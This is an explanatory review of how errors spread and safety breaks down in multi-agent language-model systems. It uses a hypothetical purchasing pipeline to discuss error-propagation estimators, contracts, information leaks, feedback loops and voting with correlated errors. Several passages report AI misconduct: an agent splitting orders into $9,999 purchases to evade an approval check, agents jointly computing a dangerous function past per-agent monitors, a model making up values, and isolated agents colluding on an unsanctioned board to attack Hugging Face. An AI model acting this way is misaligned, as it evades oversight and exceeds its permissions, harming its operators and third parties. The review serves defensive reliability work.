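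REPA's performance also varied by subject. The researchers built a benchmark of ten settings, seven on subjects such as DNA and blockchain and three from existing question sets, each with 100 questions for fitting and 30 for testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the average error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For DNA, REPA predicted both the ranking and the sizes accurately, with a correlation of 0.93 and an error of 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the error was 0.39. Predictions tended to be worse in settings where the 14-billion-weight model answered fewer questions correctly on its own, although ten settings are too few to establish a clear pattern.

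### Choosing where to intervene

The researchers also used REPA to choose one component to receive more information. They retrieved passages relevant to each question and gave them only to that component. Compared with using no retrieved passages, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens.

Much of this gain may come from the passages themselves. The test used ordinary questions without inserted errors, so it measured the benefit of extra evidence, not recovery from a known fault. A better test of REPA's choice is to compare it with giving the same passages to the first component or components in the workflow. REPA's choice was more accurate on all three models and used fewer tokens. Giving the passages to every component used nearly twice as many tokens as following REPA's choice, and was more accurate for the two smaller models but less accurate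 for the largest. The researchers did not try a component chosen at random, so the results don't show how much a careful choice matters.

In a separate experiment that did include a random choice, the researchers disabled one or two components by replacing their prompts with an instruction to return a placeholder, then let each method choose one original prompt to restore. Accuracy was about 17% with the faults and 32% with every component working. Restoring the component that REPA picked raised it to about 31%, which was better than restoring a random component, the last one or the one whose output had changed most. This version of REPA subtracts the deterioration that a component inherits from earlier ones, so it is less likely to pick a component that only passed on an earlier failure. But the faults were unusually easy to recognise because a disabled component produced no real content,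 and a component that returned a plausible but wrong supplier would be harder to find.

### What susceptibility leaves out

Susceptibility measures how strongly the final answer changes after someone inserts an error. Yu and colleagues state that it is not a failure probability. To calculate the purchasing system's failure probability per demand, the company would also need to know how often each component makes its own errors, what kinds of errors it makes, and how often the resulting changes make an order wrong.

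REPA also doesn't predict how components will behave together from separate tests of each one. The researchers fit separate maps for each model, each workflow and each component's place in that workflow, using inputs and outputs recorded while the whole system runs. A company would therefore have to build the system before it could fit the maps, though they are still useful for finding weak points.

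In each experiment, all the components were also copies of one general-purpose Qwen model with different role prompts. Yu and colleagues leave systems that combine different models to future work. Separately finetuned components could respond to errors quite differently. The finetuned model that Lv and colleagues tested, for example, made up values when a tool redirected it. A component like that could turn a clear warning into a plausible-looking error, and maps fitted to the general model wouldn't predict this.

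### Learning from right and wrong senders

After a system has finished a case, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop) estimates how likely each component's answer is to be wrong. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) designed it to account for components that may correct a bad message or misuse a good one. In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, a higher risk of error in one component could never lower the estimated risk in the next.

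For each message, a small neural network reads a numerical summary of the task, the two components' roles and what each wrote. It produces two numbers. The first, δ⁰, is the effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and the second, δ¹, is the effect if the sender was wrong. Since nobody yet knows which is true, the method weights them by the sender's estimated risk r. With one sender, the receiver's risk is

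σ(b + (1 − r)δ⁰ + rδ¹), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The number b comes from signs of the receiver's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. When there are several senders, the method adds their effects. It starts with the first component and uses each estimated risk to calculate the next.

Suppose the extractor has an 80% risk of error and b is −2, which alone would give the tool-call writer a 12% risk. If the writer copied the extractor's record, the network might produce δ⁰ = −0.5 and δ¹ = 2, and the writer's risk would rise to 38%. If the writer ignored the record and used the email, δ¹ might instead be −1, and the writer's risk would fall to about 5%.

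The tests used three arrangements of four components, with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, medical and general questions. AUROC measured how well each method ranked wrong answers as riskier than right ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop scored higher than a method that read only the receiver's text. Averaged over all three arrangements, IE-Prop's score was about 0.05 higher than PropUQ-MAS's.

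To test whether earlier components matter, the researchers replaced the sender's calculated risk with an estimate based only on its own uncertainty. In sequential systems, the full calculation raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655, a gain of 0.024, though the paper's abstract reports 0.03. The improvement appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so it is probably real, but an AUROC of 0.655 is weak. A company that had a person check the 10% of orders rated riskiest would miss many errors and check many good orders.

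The two learned effects also may not mean what their names suggest. Ganguly and colleagues gave IE-Prop the senders' true labels, then swapped right and wrong. If the effects had their intended meaning, the swap should have made predictions worse. It did in sequential systems, but it improved predictions in hierarchical ones. Extra training on the senders' true labels fixed this and barely changed the ordinary predictions. IE-Prop can therefore predict errors without having learned how components correct or spread them, so its two effects are not a reliable way to diagnose a system.

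### Forecasts for a new workflow

Neither REPA nor IE-Prop has been shown to work on a workflow it wasn't fitted to. REPA was tested on new questions, but its maps came from the same workflows. Ganguly and colleagues came somewhat closer by training IE-Prop on two datasets and testing it on the third, but they kept the same arrangement of components. On the unfamiliar data, IE-Prop largely lost its advantage over PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training. IE-Prop's AUROC ranged from 0.546 to 0.755, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error in seven of nine comparisons.

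In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast on new workflows, and it failed. They studied information lost between stages. In their main pipeline, one model solved a mathematics problem in four calls, and each call after the first saw only the previous call's output. On one set of problems, gemma-3-12B answered 15.0% correctly. Its accuracy was 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% when it used a single call.

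The wording of one stage's instruction strongly affected this loss. In a three-stage version, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when an early stage had to list the quantities and the question. The loss fell to 7 points when the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The purchasing company could lose information in the same way. If an email asks for ten chairs, or twelve if the supplier offers a discount, an extractor with a single quantity field can't pass on the condition.

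Bu and colleagues then wrote a rule to predict which stage would lose accuracy. Under this rule, a stage would lose accuracy if it could only write a final expression, but not if it could reason through the problem again. They fixed seven predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of the predictions could distinguish this rule from a simpler one based only on what the previous stage passed on. The rule was wrong on three of those four, and the fourth test was void. The simpler rule correctly predicted, for all four models tested, that a stage would lose accuracy after a condensed message even if it could reason again.

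After this result, they recommend measuring the stages one at a time. If only one stage can be given the original problem again, it should be one that comes after the point where information is lost. In pipelines with a single such point late in the sequence, this worked better than giving the problem to the stage before the loss, for all seven models on both problem sets. On one set, giving it to the earlier stage did slightly more harm than good for every model.

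The purchasing company could run a small version of the missing experiment. It could insert errors into the workflow for new orders and record how often each component copies, corrects or worsens them. Before running the workflow for returns, which uses some of the same finetuned models, it would write down how often it expects an error to reach the final tool call, then compare that forecast with the result. Repeating the comparison after retraining the extractor would show whether measurements from the old copy still apply to the new one.

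## Feedback, shared state and properties of the whole system

Even if every component in the purchasing system passes its own tests, the system can still do something that none of those tests would reveal. A component may receive input that its tests left out. Several actions may be acceptable individually but unacceptable together, or an output may become an input weeks later. Software engineers deal with mismatched inputs by writing a contract for each component, and some researchers now do the same for language-model agents.

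### Guarantees that chain

A contract pairs an assumption A about a component's input with a guarantee G about its output. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. Suppose the extractor satisfies the contract (A₁, G₁) and the tool-call writer satisfies (A₂, G₂). If G₁ implies A₂, then G₂ holds whenever A₁ does, and an engineer can conclude this without knowing how either component works. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

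Suppose the extractor guarantees a valid JSON record with a site from the company's list and a whole-number quantity from 1 to 500. The writer assumes valid JSON, a site from the same list and a quantity from 1 to 1,000. Every record that meets the guarantee also meets the assumption, so the contracts connect. They wouldn't connect if the extractor could also return "unknown" as a quantity. An engineer could find that mismatch by comparing the two contracts before running anything.

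A finetuned model may not produce valid JSON every time, but ordinary code can check each record and stop the invalid ones, so the writer never receives one, however unpredictable the extractor is. Requests whose records are stopped go no further, so code can't ensure that every valid request ends in an order.

This contract would still let through a record for 12 chairs when the email asked for 10. Ruling that out requires a guarantee about the email, which the writer doesn't see. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), a work on verifying ordinary software, has a similar restriction, because the formula that links two contracts may refer only to what the two components share.

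Simple checks can't verify some assumptions. Suppose the company adds a model that summarises long email threads for the checker, which relies on each summary being faithful. Code can confirm that every number and supplier in the summary appears in the thread. But if the thread contains a request for ten chairs, or twelve if the supplier offers a discount, the summary "twelve chairs" will pass even though it omits the condition.

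The guarantee is then only a rate. If 3% of summaries are unfaithful and the checker goes wrong on 2% of the faithful ones, the pair goes wrong on at most 5% of threads, whether or not the failures coincide. People have to judge a sample of summaries to establish the 3%, and the figure applies only to threads like those in the sample. A second model could screen the summaries. If it caught 80% of the unfaithful ones and passed 98% of the faithful ones, about 0.6% of those it passed would be unfaithful. The contract would then depend on the screening model's error rates, which may be higher on the threads that the summariser got wrong.

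### Contracts for language-model agents

*Agent Contracts* (2026) uses only terms that code can check, such as resource budgets and minimum quality scores, and ends the run when an agent breaks one. Even a budget is awkward to enforce, because the number of tokens a model uses varies and is known only afterward.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies bad data, the assumption has failed, so an engineer knows to check the service before blaming the agent. A guarantee can also require that a certain response eventually follows each request. While a response is outstanding, the contract counts as active because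 the agent may still fulfil it.

Another approach does not depend on the model's behaviour. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), engineers prove guarantees about the tools and the environment those tools act on. The guarantees hold whichever model chooses the calls, provided that the agent is properly isolated and every tool, including the option to do nothing, meets conditions called coverage and fidelity. Engineers can combine the guarantees of two modules and use the result as one module in a larger proof. If a payment provider changes its access policy, they can trace which contracts relied on the old one. This approach suits unpredictable components well, but an agent that provably stays within a spending limit can still order 12 chairs when the company wanted 10.

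*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) attaches probabilities to contracts. Before joining the extractor to the writer, an engineer would check that the formats match and that the extractor's guarantee meets the writer's assumption. The extractor's rules must not allow anything that the writer's rules forbid. If the extractor breaks a rule and recovers, its corrected record must still be acceptable to the writer.

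If the extractor meets its contract with probability p₁, the writer with probability p₂, and the handoff between them is valid with probability p_h, the pair succeeds with probability at least p₁ × p₂ × p_h. For probabilities of 97%, 98% and 99%, the product is about 94%. This calculation assumes that once the handoff is valid, the writer's success doesn't depend on the extractor's.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this independence assumption on 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks scored by ordinary code. In 6,000 of them, both agents in the chain ran the same Mistral model. One agent failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the other on 37.2%. Multiplying their success rates predicts that both would succeed on 38%, but both succeeded on 60%. The product was a safe lower limit for this chain, but much too low to be a useful forecast.

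They also calculate a lower limit that doesn't assume independence. For four agents that attempted the same 717 tasks, the success rates of each agent, pair and group of three were enough to certify that all four succeed on at least 41% of tasks. Without the groups of three, the limit was 25%. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks, and counting those joint successes gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 50%. A company that can run its whole system should therefore do that instead of inferring the result from the parts.

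The code that checks a contract can also have bugs. In an early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, two parts stored the same data in different formats. A rule about personal data worked when the software enforced it but silently evaluated to false when the software measured compliance, so the same contract had two compliance rates.

### A secret that leaks between sound programs

An engineer can usually tell from a single run whether a component kept its contract, but some properties depend on how different runs compare. One such property in computer security is noninterference, which means that a system's secret inputs don't affect what users without clearance can see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) give the example of a policy that these users must not be able to work out which secret inputs have occurred.

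*Hypercontracts* (2021) uses a small digital system to show why checking single runs isn't enough. In a simplified version, the system has a secret bit S and a public output O. A run with S = 0 and O = 0 is acceptable on its own, and so is a run with S = 1 and O = 1, because the system might give the same output whatever the secret is. But a monitor that checks one run at a time would also approve a system that produces both runs, even though that system's output reveals the secret.

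Two components can each satisfy noninterference and still leak a secret when connected. Daryl McCullough showed this in 1987, according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), and returned to the subject in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

Program A holds a secret bit s, which is 1 if the company would pay a supplier more. It privately sends program B a random bit a, and B privately sends back a random bit b of its own. Each program then publishes one bit. A publishes s ⊕ a ⊕ b and B publishes a ⊕ b, where ⊕ means adding the bits and keeping only whether the total is even (0) or odd (1). Whatever private inputs A receives, its random bit makes its published bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of B, so neither reveals anything when tested alone. Once they are connected, a supplier can see both published bits:

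| a | b | A publishes if s = 0 | A publishes if s = 1 | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two bits always match if s is 0 and always differ if s is 1, so the supplier learns the secret by comparing them, even though neither program has a bug.

The leak requires private messages in both directions. If B sent its random bit somewhere else and A received an unrelated one, comparing the published bits would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's general conjecture that components with noninterference keep it when connected without feedback. They also gave a way to compose components with feedback that preserves noninterference. McCullough proposed replacing noninterference with restrictiveness, a property that carries over when components are connected.

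A designer can therefore remove the loop, connect the components in a special way or require a different property of each one. Keeping the secret from every component whose output suppliers can see is simpler than showing that a finetuned model's output does not depend on it.

### Safe parts that combine badly

Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose one component may add suppliers to the approved list and another may pay any supplier on it. Together they can pay a stranger, which neither can do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen with just three capabilities, when two harmless ones together give access to a forbidden third. This deliberately minimal example is enough to show that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system. A company can still list its components' permissions and check whether any combination of them allows a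 forbidden outcome.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) constructs two agents that are each safe alone but unsafe together. One agent sends a fixed number and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number, and otherwise stops. Alone, the first is safe because it runs no programs, and the second is safe because it receives no messages.

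They then show that it can be impossible to draw up a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both are on it. Suppose receiver 1 responds only to sender 1, and receiver 2 only to sender 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But the list would then also approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

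The receiver passes the isolated test only because the test never sends it a message. It would fail a contract that required safe behaviour on every possible message. But nobody can test a language model on every message, so a practical contract has to limit what the model receives, for example to records that code has checked.

Agents can also carry out a harmful task in pieces. Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can together compute a dangerous function without either requesting a dangerous program, so a perfect monitor on each agent would approve every request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a simpler hypothetical example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, in which an agent that needs approval for orders over $10,000 splits them into purchases of $9,999. Checking each purchase separately would find nothing wrong, but a program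 that added them up could detect the split.

In principle, someone could check a system with limited memory by working through every state it can reach, but the number of states multiplies with each agent. Four agents with 1,000 possible states each have a trillion joint states. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking the whole system can be extremely hard even when each agent is simple enough to check completely. These worst-case results don't show that a typical purchasing system is unsafe.

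*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) relates such failures to feature interaction, a long-standing problem in software where features that work separately conflict when combined. Engineers look for these conflicts by testing combinations of settings. Ten settings that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every on/off combination of any two settings. Those six tests may still miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of three settings.

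### When outputs return as inputs

Suppose the purchasing company adds a shared table of each employee's usual order, so that the extractor can interpret "the usual, please". The system updates the employee's entry after every order. If the extractor once writes 12 chairs instead of 10, it will read 12 as the usual number next time. The company tested the extractor with a correct table, but each saved error makes the real table less like the one in the test.

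The correction and corruption rates that Reitich used for one added model call can also describe this loop. Let γ be the chance that an update spoils a correct entry, and c the chance that it corrects a wrong one. If eₜ is the share of wrong entries after each has had t updates, then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ(1 − c) + (1 − eₜ)γ.

If both rates stay constant, the share of wrong entries approaches γ/(γ + c). The table shows what happens when all entries start correct and γ is 2%.

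| Chance of correcting a wrong entry | Wrong after 1 update | After 5 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 100% |

A test with a correct table would give the same 2% error rate in all three cases. The long-run result depends on how the extractor treats wrong entries, which that test doesn't measure. Restoring the table from verified records after every five updates would keep the share of wrong entries below 10%, even if the extractor never corrected any. Starting each task with no memory of the last, as Drexler proposes, would remove the loop, but then the extractor couldn't interpret "the usual".

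Retraining can create a slower feedback loop. If the company finetunes the extractor on last month's records, any mistakes the checker missed become training examples. A test set drawn from the same records would count those mistakes as correct, so measured accuracy could stay high while the orders got worse. The company can avoid this by having people label the test emails without seeing the extractor's answers.

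The constant rates in the formula are also a simplification. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions depend on its history of messages and events, so it may behave differently after several rounds of interaction. They recommend simulating the complete system over time and repeating each simulation from the same starting point, because the outcome varies. They also suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. For example, a company might multiply a simulated rate of 1% by five to get 5%, which is an allowance for uncertainty rather than a measured rate. This is a sensible precaution, but they give no data for choosing the factor.

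### Cascades, conformity and monoculture

Reid and colleagues wrote their analysis for the Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government. They describe several ways that a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them. Their descriptions help engineers decide what to test, but the worked examples are invented, so they don't show how often the failures occur.

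In a cascade, later agents build on an early error. In one example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents typically accept flawed input without questioning it, but the measurements are more mixed. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error did little damage on average when only one component received it, and much more when it was in the input that all the components shared.

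Conformity occurs when agents reinforce one another's errors as they communicate. To test for it, Reid and colleagues suggest asking an agent a factual question, then asking it again with made-up answers from other agents, and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. Reitich found that Llama 3.2 broke more of its own working programs when it also received material from Mistral. This is related evidence, though the extra material may have confused Llama without making it defer to Mistral.

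In a monoculture, agents share weaknesses because they come from the same or similar models, even if they never exchange a message. Reid and colleagues imagine five finetuned versions of one model that all miss the same kind of fraud. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents failed on the same tasks. When both ran the same Mistral model, at least one failed on 2,418 of the 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 90% of those. When the second agent ran a Gemma model instead, the share was 79%. The pattern also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output, so errors passed between them can't fully explain it.

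The 79% overlap between different models suggests that some tasks were hard for both. All the tasks came from six generators, and a few difficult types could account for many of the shared failures. The experiment also used general-purpose models, and finetuning the purchasing company's four components for different jobs might make their failures overlap less. But Haseeb and Tahir found that copies finetuned on different subjects shared some internal causes of misalignment, so separate training may not remove every common weakness.

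Agents can also influence one another through channels that their designers never intended. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and many acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A single incident can't establish how often this happens.

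Franco and Gershenson compare the spread of behaviour in that incident to an infection. They suggest measuring whether a dangerous behaviour dies out or reaches most of the system. The purchasing company could do something similar with ordinary errors by planting a wrong entry in a test copy of its shared table and counting the new wrong entries that result. If each wrong entry causes more than one new wrong entry on average before someone corrects it, the error will tend to spread.

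## Voting, checking and handing over uncertain cases

If the purchasing company can't stop its extractor from sometimes writing 12 chairs instead of 10, it can try to catch the mistake before anyone places the order. Three models could read the same email and vote. Code or another model could check the record, or a person could handle the emails that the system is unsure about. Engineers have long used these methods to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, but the methods work best when the parts fail for unrelated reasons.

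### Two out of three

Suppose three extractors each get 10% of emails wrong, and the vote fails whenever at least two are wrong. If their failures are independent, exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. The vote therefore fails on 2.8% of emails, just over a quarter of the rate for one extractor.

Some failures will have a common cause, such as a badly written email that misleads all three models. Let q be each component's failure probability and γ the share of it that is common. The common cause then strikes with probability c = γq. Otherwise, each component fails independently with probability r = (q − c)/(1 − c), which keeps its total at q. If the voter itself fails with probability v, the system fails with probability

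v + (1 − v)[c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)].

If common failures make up half of the 10%, c is 5% and r is about 5.3%. The system then fails on 5.8% of emails if the voter is perfect and on 6.7% if the voter fails 1% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Perfect voter | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| A quarter | 4.1% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
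| Half | 5.8% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| All | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |

Adding two more extractors would lower the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.9% if failures were independent. If half of the failures were shared by all the extractors, the rate would fall only from 5.8% to 5.1%, and no number of extractors could bring it below 5%.

A program that counts identical answers will rarely fail, but in practice the voter also has to decide whether "Leeds" and "Leeds office" are the same site and what to do when one model doesn't reply. A language model that reads three records and picks one has its own error rate. If the extractors have half their failures in common, a voter that fails 5% of the time makes the whole arrangement slightly worse than a single extractor. It also matters where in the chain the company puts the vote, because three tool-call writers that all receive the same wrong record can't correct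 it by voting.

### A vote on chemical hazards

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used this kind of calculation to assess a pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns codes such as H225, for a highly flammable liquid. The researchers had three different models read the images and vote on the codes. All three read the same saved pages, and an answer counted as correct only if its codes matched the agency's list exactly.

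Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, leaving 267. Two of the substances had a single hazard statement and seven had more than one.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0/20 | 0/70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0/18 | 7/69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
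| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0/20 | 30/70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, composed from the three models | – | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 0/20 | 1/70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The vote kept each code that a majority of the models reported, and it corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers. In the remaining case, a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The rule for missing replies then required the other two models to agree, but one of them had left out a code. The equations assume three replies, so they don't cover this case.

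GPT-5-mini never failed, so the vote protected the system against errors by the two weaker models but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Two weak components can outvote a strong one when they fail together. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a vote with the best single model, because a company that doesn't use voting would still have to choose one model.

The ranges in the last column come from a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with a prior assumption about failure rates. The researchers tried many prior assumptions and reported the lowest and highest results. To calculate the range for the vote, they combined the three models' failure probabilities as if failures were independent and assumed that the voter fails once in 1,000 cases. On the harder substances, nearly all the predicted failures come from Gemini and Qwen failing together, which has a probability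 of about 4% (0.10 × 0.43).

The composed range (0.036 to 0.062) overlaps the measured one (0.012 to 0.050) but is somewhat too high. Both ranges use the same runs, so the overlap shows only that the calculation is consistent with the data, not that the method can forecast failures on new substances.

The vote may also have been lucky. All seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen failed every time on three others. If failures were independent, we would expect both models to fail together in about three of the 70 runs, but they never did. However, if one model fails on one of the seven substances and the other fails on three, there is a 4/7 chance that they don't overlap. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed seven more times.

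The researchers' adjustment for common causes would not have revealed this risk. For unequal models, they define the common part as a share of the best model's failure probability, which was close to zero here. Even a share of 100% raised the top of the range only from 0.062 to 0.072. The calculation leaves out any weakness that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini lacks, although such a weakness could raise the failure rate on the harder substances to about 10%. The voter's reliability had a larger effect. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the range would be 0.083 to 0.108, hardly better than Gemini alone.

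If the purchasing company voted on each field separately, it could still get the right record when one extractor gets the quantity wrong and another gets the site wrong. But voting this way can also create an order that none of the models produced. If the three records are for 10 chairs in Leeds, 10 desks in York and 12 chairs in York, the result is an order for 10 chairs in York.

### What nine substances can establish

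Tunctürk and colleagues needed the system's operational profile, or mix of inputs, to combine the results for easy and hard substances into one failure probability. If a share pₖ of inputs is of kind k and the system fails on those with probability θₖ, its overall failure probability is Σ pₖθₖ. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of substances have one hazard statement and 80% have several. If those proportions were reversed, the same component results would give a failure probability between 0.010 and 0.041 instead of between 0.036 and 0.062.

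A company can estimate the profile from a log of past inputs. If m of M logged inputs are of one kind, the method in the paper puts that kind's expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the log. With s = 2, if 78 of 98 logged emails are in free text, the expected share of free-text emails is between 78% and 80%. This range is too narrow to use alone because it leaves out sampling error, which adds about eight points either way.

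The kinds of substance also have to be identifiable in advance. The researchers sorted substances by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system has to find. A deployed system would need a substitute, such as molecule size.

The 267 calls are much weaker evidence than calls on 267 different substances would be. For each substance, Qwen failed on either every run or none, so the nine runs after the first added almost no information. Seventy successes on 70 different substances would rule out a failure rate above 4.2% with 95% confidence, but seven successes on seven substances rule out only rates above 35%.

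When the researchers counted by substance instead of by call, the three models failed on none, one and three of the seven harder substances. The composed range for the vote widened to 0.048–0.407 and GPT-5-mini's to 0.004–0.335, so the data can't show which is better. The nine substances weren't a random sample, and the models may have memorized some of the classifications from their training data. The study demonstrates a method well but doesn't give a dependable failure rate for these models.

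### How often different models make the same mistake

Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the final output is chosen by majority vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that such versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well overlap too.

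*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where random choice would give about 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

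In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may exaggerate the agreement. If it counts the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Some shared errors came from the test, which had one faulty question and others that referred to documents the models didn't have. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also reports models agreeing on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

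A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong.

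Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For two models that are each wrong 32% of the time, this means that both are wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10% if they were independent. If k models have an average error correlation φ, their effective number of independent votes is

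k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. New prompts hardly changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Choosing one model from each family didn't help.

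People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of judging which of two replies is better.

Voting has also brought only modest gains for programs written by models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. Voting among three versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all three versions came from the same model, the share was 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a company shouldn't expect independent failures from running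 one model under three prompts. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. The absolute figures should be read with some caution, because the paper's other counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test.

None of these researchers tested separately finetuned components, and Kohli leaves open whether specialist finetuning would make errors more independent. Retraining one model with new seeds probably won't make them independent enough. Zhou and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa this way, and the copies shared most of their mistakes on one set of yes/no questions. With that much overlap, a vote among three copies would remove at most about a fifth of the errors.

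### What a larger panel can and can't correct

Adding models to a voting panel removes only the errors that vary from one model to another. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, the cases its majority gets wrong become those where each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that on some emails, each model has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A very large panel will get almost all of those emails right, but if the chance is 40%, it will get almost all of them wrong.

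*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the remaining error for one simple pattern of correlation. If each model is right with probability a, and the models share a fraction ρ of the hidden variation that decides whether they succeed, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 90% accurate with ρ = 0.5, it is 3.5%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) warns that other patterns can give a different limit for the same average correlation. Kohli's effective number of votes therefore shows that panels are less varied than they look, but it can't be converted directly into an error rate.

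Voting works better when wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. If five extractors report quantities of 10, 10, 12, 100 and 1, the right answer, 10, wins with two votes. But if an email mentions both 10 chairs and 12 desks, most models that get the number of chairs wrong will probably give 12.

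### Checks on form and checks on meaning

The format checks in the purchasing system's contracts compare each record with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and values, and stop any record that doesn't fit. Constrained output prevents the model from generating invalid records. At each step, the serving software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and chooses among the rest.

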